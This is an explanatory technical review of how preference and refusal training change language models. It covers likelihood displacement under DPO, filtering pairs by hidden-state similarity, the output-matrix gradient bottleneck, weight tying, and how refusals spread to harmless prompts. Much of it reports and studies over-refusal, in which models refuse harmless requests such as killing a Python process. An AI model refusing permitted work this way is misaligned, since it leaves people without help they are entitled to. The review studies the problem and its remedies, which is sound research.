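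The theory treats each hidden state as a free vector that training can move independently. In a real model, the same layers compute all the hidden states, so changing one usually changes others. The theorems also describe only the immediate direction of change, not where training ends up. Razin and colleagues could not say in general which whole replies become more likely. They know from the judge's counts that harmful replies did in the SORRY-Bench runs.

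### Finding the pairs that cause displacement

Setting all the coefficients to 1 gives a score for each pair that a researcher can compute before any DPO training. Let S₊ be the sum of the hidden states over the preferred reply and S₋ the sum over the dispreferred reply. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = S₊ · S₋ − ‖S₊‖²

A higher CHES score means more similar replies and predicts more displacement. Razin and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, two general preference datasets, by training a model separately on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the CHES ranking. On UltraFeedback, sets with higher scores always produced more displacement, and training on the lowest-scoring set made the preferred replies more likely. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other nor the similarity of their last hidden states predicted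 displacement.

CHES doesn't use the output rows, so its success suggests that in long replies the similarity of hidden states is enough to predict much of the displacement. Nobody appears to have measured how much the rows at the first differing token add.

The plain score depends on length because almost all hidden states in these models have positive dot products with each other, so a long dispreferred reply produces a high score. Razin and colleagues therefore replaced the sums with averages to filter the refusal data. If a refusal has an average hidden state of (2, 1), pairing it with another refusal at (2, 0.5) gives a score of 4.5 − 5 = −0.5, while pairing it with a harmful answer at (0, 1) gives 1 − 5 = −4. In the real data, pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals also tended to score higher than pairs with one of each.

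Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the loss of refusals. Razin and colleagues compared this with two other remedies. One adds to the DPO loss a supervised term that rewards a high probability for the preferred reply. The other uses "gold" pairs of replies written by a variety of models, in which people had labeled one reply as a refusal and the other as a non-refusal.

| Training | Refusal rate | Change in log-probability of preferred replies, Gemma | Same, Llama |
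|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | Fell sharply | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO plus a supervised term | Did not fall | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on gold pairs | Did not fall | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | Rose more than with the supervised term | −45.7 | −27.7 |

In the last row, training on filtered data still lowered the log-probability of the preferred refusals by 45.7, which makes a particular wording about 10²⁰ times less likely. Yet the models refused more often. Displacement alone therefore doesn't reduce refusals. The effect on refusals depends on whether the probability moves to other refusals or to harmful answers.

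The comparison between remedies isn't entirely fair. The gold runs used one-fifth the learning rate of the others. The filter kept only about 18 of some 370 pairs, so the model trained on the filtered data may have had much less training. Less training can't explain why refusals rose above their starting level, but a run on 18 randomly chosen pairs would have shown how much the selection contributed. The filter still worked when Razin and colleagues kept 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates dropped again when they kept more.

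### Later results on refusal training

Later studies confirm that DPO often makes preferred replies less likely, but in several of them the model keeps refusing or refuses more. In the broadest comparison, *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) trained base models from eight families to follow instructions, then ran DPO on a safety dataset. The models gave harmful answers less often, refused harmless requests more often, and wrote worse replies. The study tracked the likelihood of preferred replies in Gemma-2, where it dropped markedly during training.

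The opposite happened on SORRY-Bench, although displacement occurred in both cases. Differences in the starting models and training pairs may explain this. Razin and colleagues began with chat models that already refused most of the requests, so the probability of refusal had a lot of room to fall, and they built pairs from the models' own replies. Cherednichenko and Klypa began with base models and used pairs from an existing dataset.

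Cherednichenko and Klypa suggest that displacement contributes to over-refusal and poor quality. Their method, Suan, penalizes changes in either reply's likelihood from its starting value. It reduced both problems and nearly matched DPO on safety. But Suan also changes how much weight each pair gets, so the improvement may not come from preventing displacement.

A model can also keep refusing while the wording of its refusals gets worse. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) trained a model to refuse in Hausa, using pairs of a refusal and a compliant answer. With DPO, the model refused every harmful prompt and 11% of harmless ones, but 94–95% of its refusals were low quality. With supervised training alone, 32% or 45% of responses to harmful prompts were medium or high quality, depending on the training data. The paper attributes the drop in quality to DPO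 rewarding the gap between two replies without rewarding fluent Hausa. This is consistent with probability moving from good refusals to bad ones, as long as the compliant answers in the pairs keep it from moving to harmful replies.

Another experiment supports choosing pairs carefully. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), DPO on 5,406 filtered pairs of contrasting replies made Llama-3.1-8B safer than DPO on the larger original dataset did. The benefit could come from the contrast between replies or from better data in general.

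Preference training can also reduce refusals without any displacement. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) ran DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from different models. Refusals of harmful requests fell by an average of 9.1 percentage points in one group of models and 6.8 in another, whose late pretraining focused on safety. The votes cover general requests, and people probably prefer helpful answers to most of them, so the training may have taught the models to comply.

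Researchers also disagree about whether displacement is a fault. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues that it can be a natural part of learning complex preferences. The reference model often already assigns the preferred reply a high probability. If people like replies for many different reasons, an ideal model spreads its probability more widely, so any single reply loses some. This could explain why filtered DPO lowered the likelihood of specific refusals without harming refusal overall. It explains less well why harmful answers became more likely in a task whose only goal was to refuse.

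Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, accept the explanation by Razin and colleagues but object that the filter discards pairs that may still contain useful information, including 95% of the pairs on SORRY-Bench. Their alternative makes small random changes to the output layer, checks whether each change makes the preferred reply more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, and combines the results into one update. The practical version changes only the output layer, so the hidden states stay fixed, as in the case where Razin and colleagues prove that a single preferred token cannot lose probability. The results are consistent with less displacement, but the main tests measure general chat quality.

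*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the loss function instead and trains Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries, so it doesn't show whether the change protects refusals either. None of these studies repeats the SORRY-Bench experiment with pairs of refusals. The evidence for the large drop in refusals therefore comes from only two fairly small models and fewer than 400 training prompts.

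### How the output matrix filters the training signal

Supervised training on refusals also has to pass through the output matrix. At each position, the ideal change in the logits is y − P, the gap between the correct token and the model's probabilities that also sets the updates to token rows. It has one number per token in the vocabulary, but the layers below the output matrix receive only d numbers:

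Wᵀ(y − P) = w_y − w̄

Here w_y is the row of the correct token and w̄ is again the average row weighted by probability. Training a model to start its reply with "I" therefore moves its hidden state along the row for "I" minus the average row.

Godey and Artzi call this compression a gradient bottleneck (the gradient is the signal used in training to change each number). Over many contexts, one training step changes the table of logits in two ways, by moving the hidden states and by changing the output matrix. Each of these changes has rank at most d, so the total change has rank at most 2d, or 8,192 for Llama-3-8B. The ideal change for a large body of text can have a rank close to the size of the vocabulary, because almost every token is the correct next token somewhere. Mixtures of several softmaxes do not remove this bottleneck, because the gradient still has to pass through a hidden state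 with d numbers.

To measure how much is lost, Godey and Artzi ran GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models on web text and split each ideal change into the part that reaches the hidden states and the part that the output matrix removes. The removed part was 95–99% as long as the whole change.

The surviving part is 14% to 31% as long as the original, not 1–5%, because the two parts are at right angles and their lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem. A random matrix with Llama-3-8B's dimensions would leave a part about 18% as long, so the trained matrices seem to do about as well as chance. Godey and Artzi note that a matrix aligned with the most important directions could preserve much more.

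Losing this signal makes training less efficient. Godey and Artzi found that changing a model's logits directly along the ideal direction reduced the error far more than changing them by the same total amount through the hidden states. They also trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters with the same layers but output matrices of different rank. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss with a sixteenth of the training text. However, a rank of 32 also severely limits which probabilities a model can express, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the lost signal. The average benchmark scores of the rank-2,048 and rank-4,096 models differed by only about half a point.

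Part of the training signal that gets through goes to the wrong tokens. Godey and Artzi examined GPT-2 models on the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907." Training always pushed up the correct token most. For "May", it also pushed up other months, related verbs such as "Might" and "Must", and words that only look similar, such as "Mayhem". For "1907", it also pushed up nearby years and fragments that seem unrelated, such as "metry" and "amon". If "Sorry" behaves like "May", supervised training on refusals would mostly push up other apologies and similar-looking words, with a little noise in other tokens.

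All these measurements come from web text like that used for pretraining, and safety training differs in ways that could weaken the effect. A batch of 32 pairs with 100 tokens per reply has 6,400 positions. Its ideal change therefore has a rank of at most 6,400, so the 8,192 limit has no effect. Refusals also repeat a small set of words, which probably lowers the rank further. The compression at each position remains, because every hidden state still has only d numbers.

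The bottleneck affects only the signal that reaches the layers below the output matrix. When training updates the output matrix, the step adds a multiple of y − P to the logits of the same prompt, which is exactly the ideal direction. A developer who freezes the matrix, as in some LoRA setups, can change the logits only by moving h. A researcher could see how much this matters for safety training by repeating Godey and Artzi's projection on a set of refusals and listing the tokens that receive the surviving signal.

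## Does using one matrix for input and output make the coupling worse?

Training a model to refuse changes the rows of its output matrix. In a model with tied embeddings, the same rows represent the words of the user's message, so training that makes "sorry" a more likely output also changes how the model represents "sorry" in its input. In a model with separate matrices, changing the output rows does not directly change the input representations. No published study appears to compare refusals in models that differ only in tying, so it is unknown how much this difference matters for refusals.

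### Why developers tie, and which models do

*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) traces weight tying, the use of one matrix for input and output, to Press and Wolf and to Inan and colleagues, who showed in 2017 that it improved the predictions of recurrent networks and saved parameters. Tying saves a larger share of the parameters in small models. It would cut Pythia-70M from 70.4 million parameters to 44.7 million, but would cut Pythia-2.8B by less than 5%. A second matrix would add about 311 million parameters, or 18%, to Qwen3-1.7B. In Llama-3-8B, the second matrix is only about 7% of the total.

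Developers therefore tend to tie the input and output matrices in small models and keep them separate in large ones. The table takes its Qwen3 and OLMo entries from Lopardo and colleagues and its Llama and Gemma entries from *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025).

| Family | Tied | Separate matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | 8B and larger |
| Llama 3 | 3.2 1B, 3.2 3B | 3.1 8B |
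| OLMo | First release of OLMo-1B | OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, all sizes |
| Gemma 1 to 3 | All sizes | None |

*Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) also lists SmolLM2 as tied and DeepSeek-V3 as untied. Gemma is the main exception to the pattern. A copy of the configuration file for a 60-layer Gemma 4 model on the model-hosting site Hugging Face enables tying for a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens.

### What refusal training changes in each design

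Tying the input and output matrices matters when training or a direct edit changes the rows. It doesn't affect the push rule for steering, because steering doesn't change the rows, and it doesn't change the rank limit behind the softmax bottleneck.

In the earlier model with only "I", "Here" and "violin", the hidden state (2, 1) gives "I" a probability of 77%. Suppose a developer trains the model to begin its reply with "I", using a step size of 1 (far larger than a real one). The output update moves the three rows as follows:

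| Token | Row before | Row after |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.97, 0.73) |
| "Here" | (0.5, 1) | (0.16, 0.83) |
| "violin" | (1, −1) | (0.87, −1.06) |

If the model is tied, the last column also holds the vectors that its first layer receives when these words appear in a prompt. Training has therefore slightly changed the network's input for a question about a violin, even though "violin" never appeared in the training text. In an untied model, the training signal reaches only the input rows of tokens that appear in the text.

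The training text usually includes the refusal itself, so training an untied model can also change its input row for "sorry". The model uses that row when predicting the comma that follows "sorry", and training can adjust the row to improve this prediction. But making "sorry" a more likely next word has no direct effect on its input row.

Tying also lets changes in how a model reads a token affect how it predicts that token. For example, training a model to refuse a request containing "bomb" may change the matrix row for "bomb". A tied model also uses that row to compute the logit for "bomb" as the next token, so that logit can change on any prompt.

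These side effects are probably small for most words. An output update moves the correct token's row one way and the other rows the opposite way by the same total amount, divided among them in proportion to their probabilities. If "I" already has 95%, the other tokens share the remaining 5%, and most of that goes to plausible alternatives such as "Here" rather than to "violin". But optimizers such as Adam rescale updates, which can enlarge the effect of a tiny gradient. Training also adjusts the layers above the input, which may compensate for a changed row.

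It is also unclear whether reading the changed row for "sorry" would make a refusal more likely. The update moves the row toward a hidden state from the end of the network, but the first layers may respond to that direction differently from the output matrix. Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Weight Tying* that ordinary tying doesn't keep the input and output roles consistent during training. They propose constructing the matrices so that scoring exactly reverses reading. In models with 256 million to 1.3 billion parameters, they report that this made light fine-tuning more predictable after continued pretraining, but involved a trade-off when training from scratch.

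### The output role shapes the shared matrix

When the matrices are separate, training gives them very different rows. In an untied version of OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.012 between a token's input row and its output row. *LatentLens* (2026) also reports averages near zero for untied models. A tied matrix uses the same row for both roles, and training favors the output role.

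Lopardo and colleagues compared the tied release of OLMo-1B with the untied one. The models use different coordinates, so they first fitted a linear map from one matrix to the other. After alignment, the tied matrix had an average similarity of 0.719 with the untied output matrix and 0.525 with the untied input matrix. The two releases trained on different versions of a dataset, which may explain some of the difference between the models. But the tied matrix was also more similar to the untied output matrix in comparisons of GPT-Neo-2.7B with Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-8B.

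They then trained a tied OLMo-1B and measured how much the matrix's input and output roles each contributed to its gradient. Over the first 1,000 steps, about 70% came from the output side. To test whether this imbalance causes the resemblance, they multiplied the input gradient by five in another run. After 10,000 steps, the matrix's similarity to an untied input matrix had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to an untied output matrix had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but they are small and come from single training runs. Scaling the gradient did not consistently improve benchmark results.

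The early layers seem to have a harder task in tied models. Lopardo and colleagues used a logit lens with a learned correction for each layer to measure how closely early predictions matched the final ones. At the input, the mismatch was about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo-1B and 7.0 in the untied one. The gap narrowed in later layers, which may compensate for the larger initial mismatch, so the measurement doesn't establish that the tied model processes prompts less well.

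For refusals, these results suggest that tying mainly lets changes in how the model writes tokens affect how it reads them. However, the 70% figure comes from the start of pretraining. Safety training begins much later, when the model may already predict many of the refusal's words well. The output gradient at those positions would then be small, so the balance between the matrix's input and output roles could be different.

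### Do tied matrices have more overlap between rows?

If tying forced unrelated words closer together, it would make the side effects of steering worse. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They trained small OLMo-style models with and without tying and measured the output matrix in two ways.

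The first measure is effective rank, which describes how evenly the matrix uses its dimensions. If σₖ is the k-th singular value and pₖ is its share of the sum of all singular values, then

effective rank = exp( −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ )

Kulkarni and colleagues report this as a percentage of the largest possible value. A matrix with two equal singular values scores 100%, while one whose singular values have shares of 90% and 10% scores 69%. The second measure is the cosine similarity between two rows, averaged over all pairs of different tokens.

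| Model size, excluding embeddings | Effective rank, tied | Effective rank, untied | Average cosine, tied | Average cosine, untied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 56.2% | 48.7% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 28 million | 81.0% | 74.4% | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 75 million | 87.6% | 84.6% | 0.56 | 0.66 |

At every size, the tied matrix has the higher effective rank and the lower average cosine. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that rows which also serve as inputs must be easier to tell apart. Taken at face value, these measurements imply less overlap between words and therefore less coupling.

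But average cosine is a poor measure of that overlap. If we scale every row to length 1, the average cosine over all pairs is almost exactly the squared length of the average row. So it mostly measures the component that all rows share, which doesn't affect probabilities.

The shared component can also explain most of the difference in effective rank. If all rows had the same length and, apart from the shared component, spread evenly in every direction, the cosines in the table would imply that tying raises effective rank by about 7.3, 5.5 and 2.8 percentage points. The measured increases are 7.5, 6.6 and 3.0. Tying seems to shrink the shared component, but these averages give little information about whether "sorry" overlaps more or less with unrelated words.

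Other training choices can also matter more than tying. Among the 28-million-parameter models with similar losses, effective rank ranged from about 40% to 80% and depended strongly on batch size and weight decay. The models in the table are tiny, with at most 768 hidden dimensions, and have no chat training.

A word's nearest neighbors are more informative. Shravan found them in the input matrices of six models, some tied and some untied, after subtracting the average row. In both designs, the closest rows mostly belonged to the same word with different capitalization, spacing or punctuation. In DeepSeek-V3, for example, the five nearest neighbors of "run" were all variants of "run". The closest neighbors of "sorry" are therefore probably variants of "sorry", much as the refusal direction in the tied Qwen3-1.7B favored forms of "as". This is only indirect evidence about output rows in the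 untied models, since Shravan examined their input matrices.

### Why a small tied model and a large untied one can't settle it

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) reports results that seem to contradict those of Kulkarni and colleagues. For dozens of released models, Guha calculated the mean cosine similarity between input rows and added two standard deviations. A higher value indicates more overlap. The value was 0.29 for the tied Llama 3.2 3B and 0.06 for the untied Llama 3.1 8B. Nearly all the models with values above 0.2 were tied.

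This comparison is between the shared matrix of a tied model and the input matrix of an untied one. The untied model doesn't use its input matrix to score words, so the low overlap in that matrix doesn't show whether the model's output rows overlap less than the tied model's.

Researchers who compare a small tied model with a large untied one might also mistake a difference that comes with size for an effect of using separate matrices. Gemma 3 ties its embeddings at every size, yet Guha's measure falls from 0.20 in the 1B model to 0.07 in the 27B model. Even Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the closest pair on either side of Qwen's cutoff for tying, have different numbers of hidden dimensions (2,560 and 4,096, or about 59 and 37 tokens per dimension).

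A few researchers have trained better-matched pairs of tied and untied models, but they measured prediction and general abilities rather than refusals. In *Onóna*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that separate matrices raised the loss by 0.009 nats in a model with 142 million parameters and by 0.003 in one with 330 million. *Leviathan* (2026) attributes the weak performance of an untied model at the 400-million scale to the difficulty of learning two large matrices within its training budget. Even these pairs differ in size, because the second matrix adds parameters. Luo and colleagues' smaller model grew from 142 million to 181 million.

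Earlier evidence shows that some forms of coupling don't require tying. Pythia-410M and Llama-3-8B-Instruct both have separate input and output matrices. In Pythia-410M, the preference for "seven" that Madl studied spread through similar output rows. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was one of the two models that refused less after the preference training by Razin and colleagues.

A researcher could test how tying affects refusals without training a new model from scratch. They could copy a tied chat model's matrix and use one copy for input and the other for output. The original and modified models would give identical answers at first. After giving both the same refusal training, the researcher could compare how often each refuses harmless messages that contain words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and similar messages that don't. The training would have to update the matrices, which some LoRA setups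 freeze. This comparison would isolate the effect of tying during refusal training, but not its effect during pretraining.

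## Do shared refusal words explain over-refusal?

A model scores "Sorry" with the same row of its output matrix on every prompt, so training that raises the word's score on a dangerous request can also raise it on a harmless one. But the model also uses that row for recipe requests, which models rarely refuse, so the shared word alone can't explain which harmless requests a model refuses.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

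*XSTest* (2023) introduced a test set with 250 safe prompts worded much like unsafe requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" A model's over-refusal rate is the share of such prompts it refuses, and its compliance rate is the share it answers. The set also contains 200 unsafe prompts, because a model could get a perfect score on the safe ones by never refusing anything.

The XSTest prompts are short, simple English questions of a few types, so a good score doesn't show that a model handles other harmless requests well. OR-Bench, a later benchmark, has 80,000 machine-written prompts, and researchers often use a subset of about 1,300 hard ones.

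Scores also depend on the method used to identify refusals. For one steered version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports a compliance rate of 78% with a keyword filter, 74% with GPT-4o as the judge and 90% with GPT-5.1, all on the same test set. Question format matters too. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that models refused more often when the prompt didn't force them to pick an answer. In a task about offensive language, Llama-3-8B refused 55% of these open prompts.

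### How a refusal carries over to another prompt

When a developer trains a model to answer a dangerous request with "Sorry", a training step of size η raises the word's logit on a second prompt by η (1 − P("Sorry")) (h · h′), as in the earlier example of pipe bombs and pressure cookers. The dot product h · h′ equals the lengths of the two hidden states times the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose η times the two lengths is 2, and "Sorry" starts at 10% on both prompts, with "Here" as the only alternative.

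| Cosine between hidden states | Rise in the logit of "Sorry" on the second prompt | New probability of "Sorry" there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.62 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 14% |

The refusal word's probability rises so much because the logit of "Here" falls by as much as its own logit rises. One prompt affects another through the shared row, and the size of the effect depends on how similar the prompts are.

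Razin and colleagues found that hidden states in real models mostly have positive dot products with each other. Training a model to refuse one prompt with "Sorry" should therefore slightly raise that word's logit on almost every prompt. Training on harmless requests pushes the same output rows the other way. With both kinds of example, the difference between the rows for "Sorry" and "Here" becomes a linear classifier, which can separate even very similar prompts. For instance, the hidden states (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) have a cosine of 0.92. If the row for "Sorry" minus the row for "Here" is (0, 10), "Sorry" gets 88% of the two words' combined probability on the first prompt and 12% on the second. Sharing a refusal word makes over-refusal likely when the training data lack harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but not unavoidable.

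Training also changes the layers that compute h′. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) treats this as a separate term. For a small step, the change in all the logits on the second prompt is approximately

η [ (h · h′) δ + W Θ Wᵀ δ ]

Here δ is the list of gaps between the desired and actual probabilities on the first prompt, and Θ describes how strongly training the lower layers on the first prompt changes the second prompt's hidden state. Through either term, training the model to refuse one prompt can make it more likely to refuse another. Freezing the output matrix removes only the first term.

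### Refusals spread further to more similar requests

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the role of similarity directly. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from harmful requests in their refusal training data. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless version at three increasing distances from the original.

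Two models were trained on a mixture of refusals and ordinary instructions. The first, a version of Llama 3 whose refusals had been removed beforehand, learned to refuse from the first word. The second, Llama 2, learned to write a short agreeable phrase before refusing.

| Harmless request | Llama 3, refusals before training | After | Llama 2, refusals before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
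| Harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Same content, reworded | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Rewritten freely | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

Refusals become less common as the wording moves away from the training data, as the derivation predicts. The Llama 2 results also show that a model can over-refuse without being trained to begin its responses with a refusal, although the refusals that follow the agreeable phrase still use shared output rows.

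The same Llama 3 model also refused 96% of grade-school math problems, up from none, so refusal had spread to content unrelated to burglary or weapons. Replacing about 22,000 ordinary instructions in the training data with 248 harmless versions of the harmful requests cut math refusals to 1%. It also cut refusals of hard OR-Bench prompts from almost 100% to 59%, but the model then failed to refuse 8% of harmful SORRY-Bench requests, up from 1%.

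The shared output matrix doesn't make this spread to math inevitable. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning with the ordinary instructions instead, the model refused 98% of the OR-Bench prompts but none of the math problems. All these models scored refusal words with a shared matrix, so the difference must come from how training changed that matrix's rows and the layers below it.

They also compared vectors from the later layers of Llama 2 at the end of each prompt. Harmless prompts that the model refused were closer to the harmless versions of training requests than prompts it answered were. This is weaker evidence that similarity causes refusal, because the vectors at that position could be similar because the model is about to refuse.

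### Similar gradients on harmful and harmless prompts

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* extends the comparison from hidden states to gradients. It fine-tunes Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. During training, the probability of refusing a question about "terminating" disliked people rose and fell together with the probability of refusing one about eliminating jobs at a company. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% for part of training.

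To measure how strongly one prompt affects another, let J(x) be the table of slopes of the logits with respect to the model's weights on prompt x. The influence of training on x over the logits for x′ is then

K(x′, x) = J(x′) J(x)ᵀ

The paper measures similarity by dividing the overall size of this table by the size of K(x′, x′). Across 25 prompts of each type, the similarity between harmful and seemingly harmful prompts was high and stayed fairly stable throughout safety training.

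This number measures the size of an influence but not its sign, so only the parallel rise in refusal probabilities shows that the influence favors refusing. It also depends on how large the gradients are, which may help explain the odd result that seemingly harmful prompts were more similar to ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts were to each other. Because the calculation covers the last few layers together with the output matrix, it can't show how much of the similarity comes from shared output rows.

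The proposed remedy adds a short stage before safety training, which is itself unchanged. This stage uses 250 safe prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones, and trains the model to give the two groups different vectors at a middle layer, with all later layers frozen. Because the remedy trains on XSTest prompts, OR-Bench is a fairer test of it.

| Model | OR-Bench compliance, standard safety training | With XSTest prompts added to the training data | With the separation stage | Safe replies to harmful requests, standard | Same, with the separation stage |
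|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% |

In all three models, separating the prompts worked better than adding the same harmless prompts to safety training. But the two larger models' replies became somewhat worse, winning only about 46% of comparisons with replies from the standard versions. The gradient similarity between harmful and seemingly harmful prompts was much lower after the separation stage.

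The paper's proof that moving the middle-layer vectors apart must lower this similarity contains an error. It bounds the similarity by a product of two lengths, then treats that product as no larger than the corresponding dot product, but a dot product is never larger than the product of the lengths. The measured improvement doesn't depend on the proof, and it shows that changing how the lower layers represent prompts can reduce over-refusal. This result is consistent with both the output-row channel and an explanation based on how the model processes the prompt.

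### Near-duplicates with different verdicts

Models sometimes answer one wording of a harmless request and refuse another, although two versions should usually get the same response if similarity controls how far refusals spread. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied such cases in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, using about 10,000 prompts built from 2,000 seeds and their paraphrases.

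The researchers compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model had answered. They scored each pair by how much the prompts differed in their token vectors, the probabilities the model gave their tokens, and how predictable they were to the model overall. A refusal with an average score of at least 0.75 counted as confused. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals were confused, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

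Much of this hundredfold gap comes from the 0.75 cutoff. The average scores were 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, with standard deviations of 0.038 and 0.034. If the scores were normally distributed, about 37% of Mistral's refusals and 1% of Qwen's would pass the cutoff. A high score can also mean that the two prompts differ more, because the paraphrases only had to pass a fairly loose similarity test. The safest conclusion is that two models can refuse equally often but have different boundaries between the prompts they refuse and those they answer.

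Near that line, the models can easily refuse one wording and answer another, because Anonto and colleagues had them always write the most likely token. If "Sorry" leads "Here" by 0.05 logits on one wording and trails by 0.05 on another, its probability changes only from 51% to 49%, yet the model refuses the first and answers the second. The small difference could come from how the lower layers treat a risky word or from the last multiplication, so these flips don't favor either explanation.

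### Does the model misread the prompt?

The rival explanation is that the lower layers mistakenly represent a harmless request as harmful before the model scores any output word. On this account, the model then refuses as it should for a harmful request.

*ProSafePrune* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) supports it with classifiers trained to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts by their vectors at each layer. In the early layers of both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, the classifiers rated harmless prompts with risky words as harmful. They separated these prompts from harmful ones better in the middle layers. In the deeper layers, the harmfulness ratings for these prompts rose again in Llama 2 but stayed much lower in Llama 3. Llama 2 also refused 38.5% of harmless prompts on one benchmark, compared with 10.5% for Llama 3.

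They then edited the weights of selected middle layers to remove the components that pushed these harmless prompts toward harmful ones. Llama-2-7B's average compliance rose from 49.2% to 84.5% across four over-refusal benchmarks, and it still refused 98.5% and 94% of the harmful requests on two other benchmarks. Editing the middle layers therefore removed most over-refusals without changing the output matrix's rows for the refusal words.

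But this kind of classifier may detect a coming refusal rather than harmfulness, because Llama 2 refuses nearly all harmful prompts and answers most ordinary ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) distinguishes the two by comparing vectors at the last token of the user's request with vectors at the last token of the whole input, which comes after markers added by the chat format.

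When the model refused a harmless prompt, the prompt's hidden state at the end of the request tended to be closer to those of harmless prompts it answered than to those of harmful prompts it refused. Just before the reply, the reverse was true. The model seems to have represented these requests correctly and then refused them anyway, which is the best evidence that misreading doesn't fully explain over-refusal. This doesn't show that the output matrix is at fault, because the refusal is already visible in the hidden layers before the model scores its first word.

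Other results suggest that this later signal, the refusal direction, is closely tied to refusal words. In slides on the work, Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2. They added each direction to a harmless request followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm. The harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while the refusal direction left it at "No". A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a post on this research, objected that answering "No" isn't declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by directly eliciting words that mean refusal.

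Over-refusals also differ from one another inside a model. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B harmless tasks involving sensitive text, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. The vectors for refused tasks stayed near those for answered tasks of the same type. At layer 17, the average over-refusal direction had a cosine of 0.41 with the direction for refusals of harmful requests. If the same signal for refusal words were behind every refusal, we would expect a higher cosine. However, the harmful requests also differed from the harmless tasks in format and topic, which could lower the cosine even if the same signal ultimately produced both kinds of refusal.

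### The same prompt with a different opening

Forcing the first words of a reply changes refusal behavior without changing the model's representation of the prompt. In these models, each position can draw only on earlier text, so the vectors for the prompt's tokens are the same whatever follows. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) forced the first words of replies to the XSTest prompts from Olmo-3-7B, a base model without chat training. They sampled eight replies per prompt and had another model judge them.

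| Forced opening | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Harmful replies to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| "I'm sorry" | 99.4% | 89.1% | 0.1% |
| "Okay" after a period and paragraph break | 81.9% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| "Okay," after a space | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |

When its reply was forced to begin with "I'm sorry", the model refused almost everything, sometimes including the question about the Python process. Misreading the prompts can't explain the jump in refusals from 5.5% to 89.1%, because the reading was the same in both cases, so the opening words can cause over-refusal by themselves. The judge also saw the forced apology, so it may have counted some helpful replies as refusals, but probably not enough to explain such a large increase.

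The result shows what happens after the model has written an apology, whereas the derivation concerns how likely the model is to write one. The result therefore doesn't mean that most natural over-refusals start with a mistaken choice of opening. When the model chose its own opening, it refused only 5.5% of the safe prompts, so something about those prompts must have made a refusal more likely.

"Okay" after a paragraph break produced more selective refusals. Most of the benefit came from refusing more unsafe prompts, while refusals of safe ones fell by about 3 prompts in 250. The model often went on to restate the request and consider how to respond, as in the reasoning examples from its training data. When "Okay" followed a space instead, the model often answered immediately, even if the request was harmful. The effect of an opening thus depends on what followed similar text in training,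 and it varies between models. Wang and colleagues found that in two Qwen3 base models, the apology worked much as it did in Olmo, but "Okay" after a paragraph break reduced refusals of unsafe prompts.

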